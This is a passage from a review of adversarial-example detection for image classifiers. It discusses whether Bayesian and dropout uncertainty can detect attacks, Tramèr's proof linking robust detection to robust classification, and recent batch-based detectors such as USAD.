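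The same examples also fooled Bayesian neural networks that the attacker had not seen, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. When Grosse and colleagues transferred ordinary Carlini-Wagner examples instead, the Bayesian networks were generally uncertain about the ones they misclassified. The two kinds of model had apparently learned similar patterns of uncertainty, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures cannot serve as a defence.

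That conclusion is broad for the evidence behind it. All the tasks had only two classes, which is the hardest case for a method based on disagreement, and the Gaussian processes were trained on just 750 examples. The results for Bayesian networks are histograms of uncertainty, without a detection rate or a false positive rate. Still, dropout's gaps are unlikely to be the only problem, because the attack also worked on a different kind of model whose uncertainty has no such gaps.

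### From robust detection to robust classification

A theoretical result gives another reason to doubt high detection rates. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that anyone with a robust detector could use it to build a robust classifier. In his definition, a detector is robust on an image up to distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance. The classifier built from it is robust up to $\varepsilon/2$ and works as follows:

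1. Run the detector on the input, and output its label if it accepts.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ for one that it accepts, and output that input's label.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. If an attacker has moved an image by at most $\varepsilon/2$, the original lies within the search range and the detector accepts it, so the search always finds an accepted image. Any such image is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from the altered image and so at most $\varepsilon$ from the original. The detector is robust up to that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. A similar argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

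Conversely, a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\varepsilon$. If computing time does not matter, allowing a system to reject inputs therefore at most doubles the size of the attack it can withstand.

Tramèr used this as a check on published claims. From a detector's false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate, he calculated a lower limit on the robust accuracy that the paper implied:

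$$\text{robust accuracy} \ge 1 - (\text{false positives} + \text{missed attacks} + \text{ordinary errors})$$

He then compared this with the best known robust classifier at half the distance. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the reported results implied a classifier far better than any that existed. Feinman's was one of the 12, but only by a small margin. Its results on CIFAR-10 implied a robust accuracy of at least 43% at an L2 distance of 2.7, while the best classifier reached 36% at half that distance.

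The small margin shows that a detector can fail badly even when its reported results look possible. Carlini and Wagner evaded the dropout score on CIFAR-10 98% of the time at a mean distance of 1.1, well below 2.7. Robust accuracy against that attack would be close to zero, not 43%. Feinman's figure came from a detector that also used the density score, but that score did not work on CIFAR-10 when Carlini and Wagner tested it.

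The reduction's search step is far too slow for real networks, so it does not yield a practical classifier. The reduction also does not prove that any particular detector is broken, because more robust classification might be possible with unlimited computing time. Tramèr considers this unlikely because research suggests that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power, and the reduction needs no extra data. The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it does not cover attacks that place a patch on part of an image if their size is measured by the patch's area.

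In his survey, he also treated results against fixed attacks as worst-case results. Many of the papers had tested only fixed attacks, so their experiments don't support some of the breakthroughs implied by the survey. He left out papers that reported only an AUC, because a single AUC gives no useful bound on robust accuracy.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent research on Bayesian models has mostly built on Feng's findings. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, found that small changes to the input can undermine a Bayesian network's uncertainty, although lowering its entropy was harder than raising it. This is consistent with the distances measured for dropout, where evading the detector required a larger change to the input than changing the label did. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) includes Feng's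 attack on accuracy and uncertainty among its standard tests, but it measures accuracy and the probability given to the right answer, not detection rates.

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that dropout uncertainty stayed stable on clean photographs of faces and rose sharply under attack, and recommends it for flagging anomalous inputs. The attacks it lists for this classifier include BIM and PGD, but Feng's dropout networks became more certain under attacks of this kind. Differences in the networks or in the size of the changes could explain the conflicting results. A sharp rise in average uncertainty also doesn't show what share of attacks would be detected, and the tests used standard attacks, which target the label but not the uncertainty score.

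*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also looks for signs of uncertainty, but it does so without dropout and compares a batch of incoming images with a set of clean ones instead of scoring each image. It tests whether the network's features are spread differently in the two groups and respond differently to random noise. The paper also argues that adversarial examples often lie near decision boundaries, but the comparison of spread doesn't depend on this, because it can detect features that are unusually concentrated as well as unusually scattered.

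With batches of only ten images, the test detected attacks almost every time when each pixel could change by up to 4 levels out of 255. The paper also reports robustness to an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner's first attempt on dropout is a reason for caution, since a detector that survives one adaptive attack can still fail against a better one. Testing a batch is also easier than judging a single image. One adversarial image among many normal ones gives a batch test little evidence of an attack, and an alarm does not identify which image caused it. Harmless changes, such as a new kind of photograph, can also trigger an alarm.
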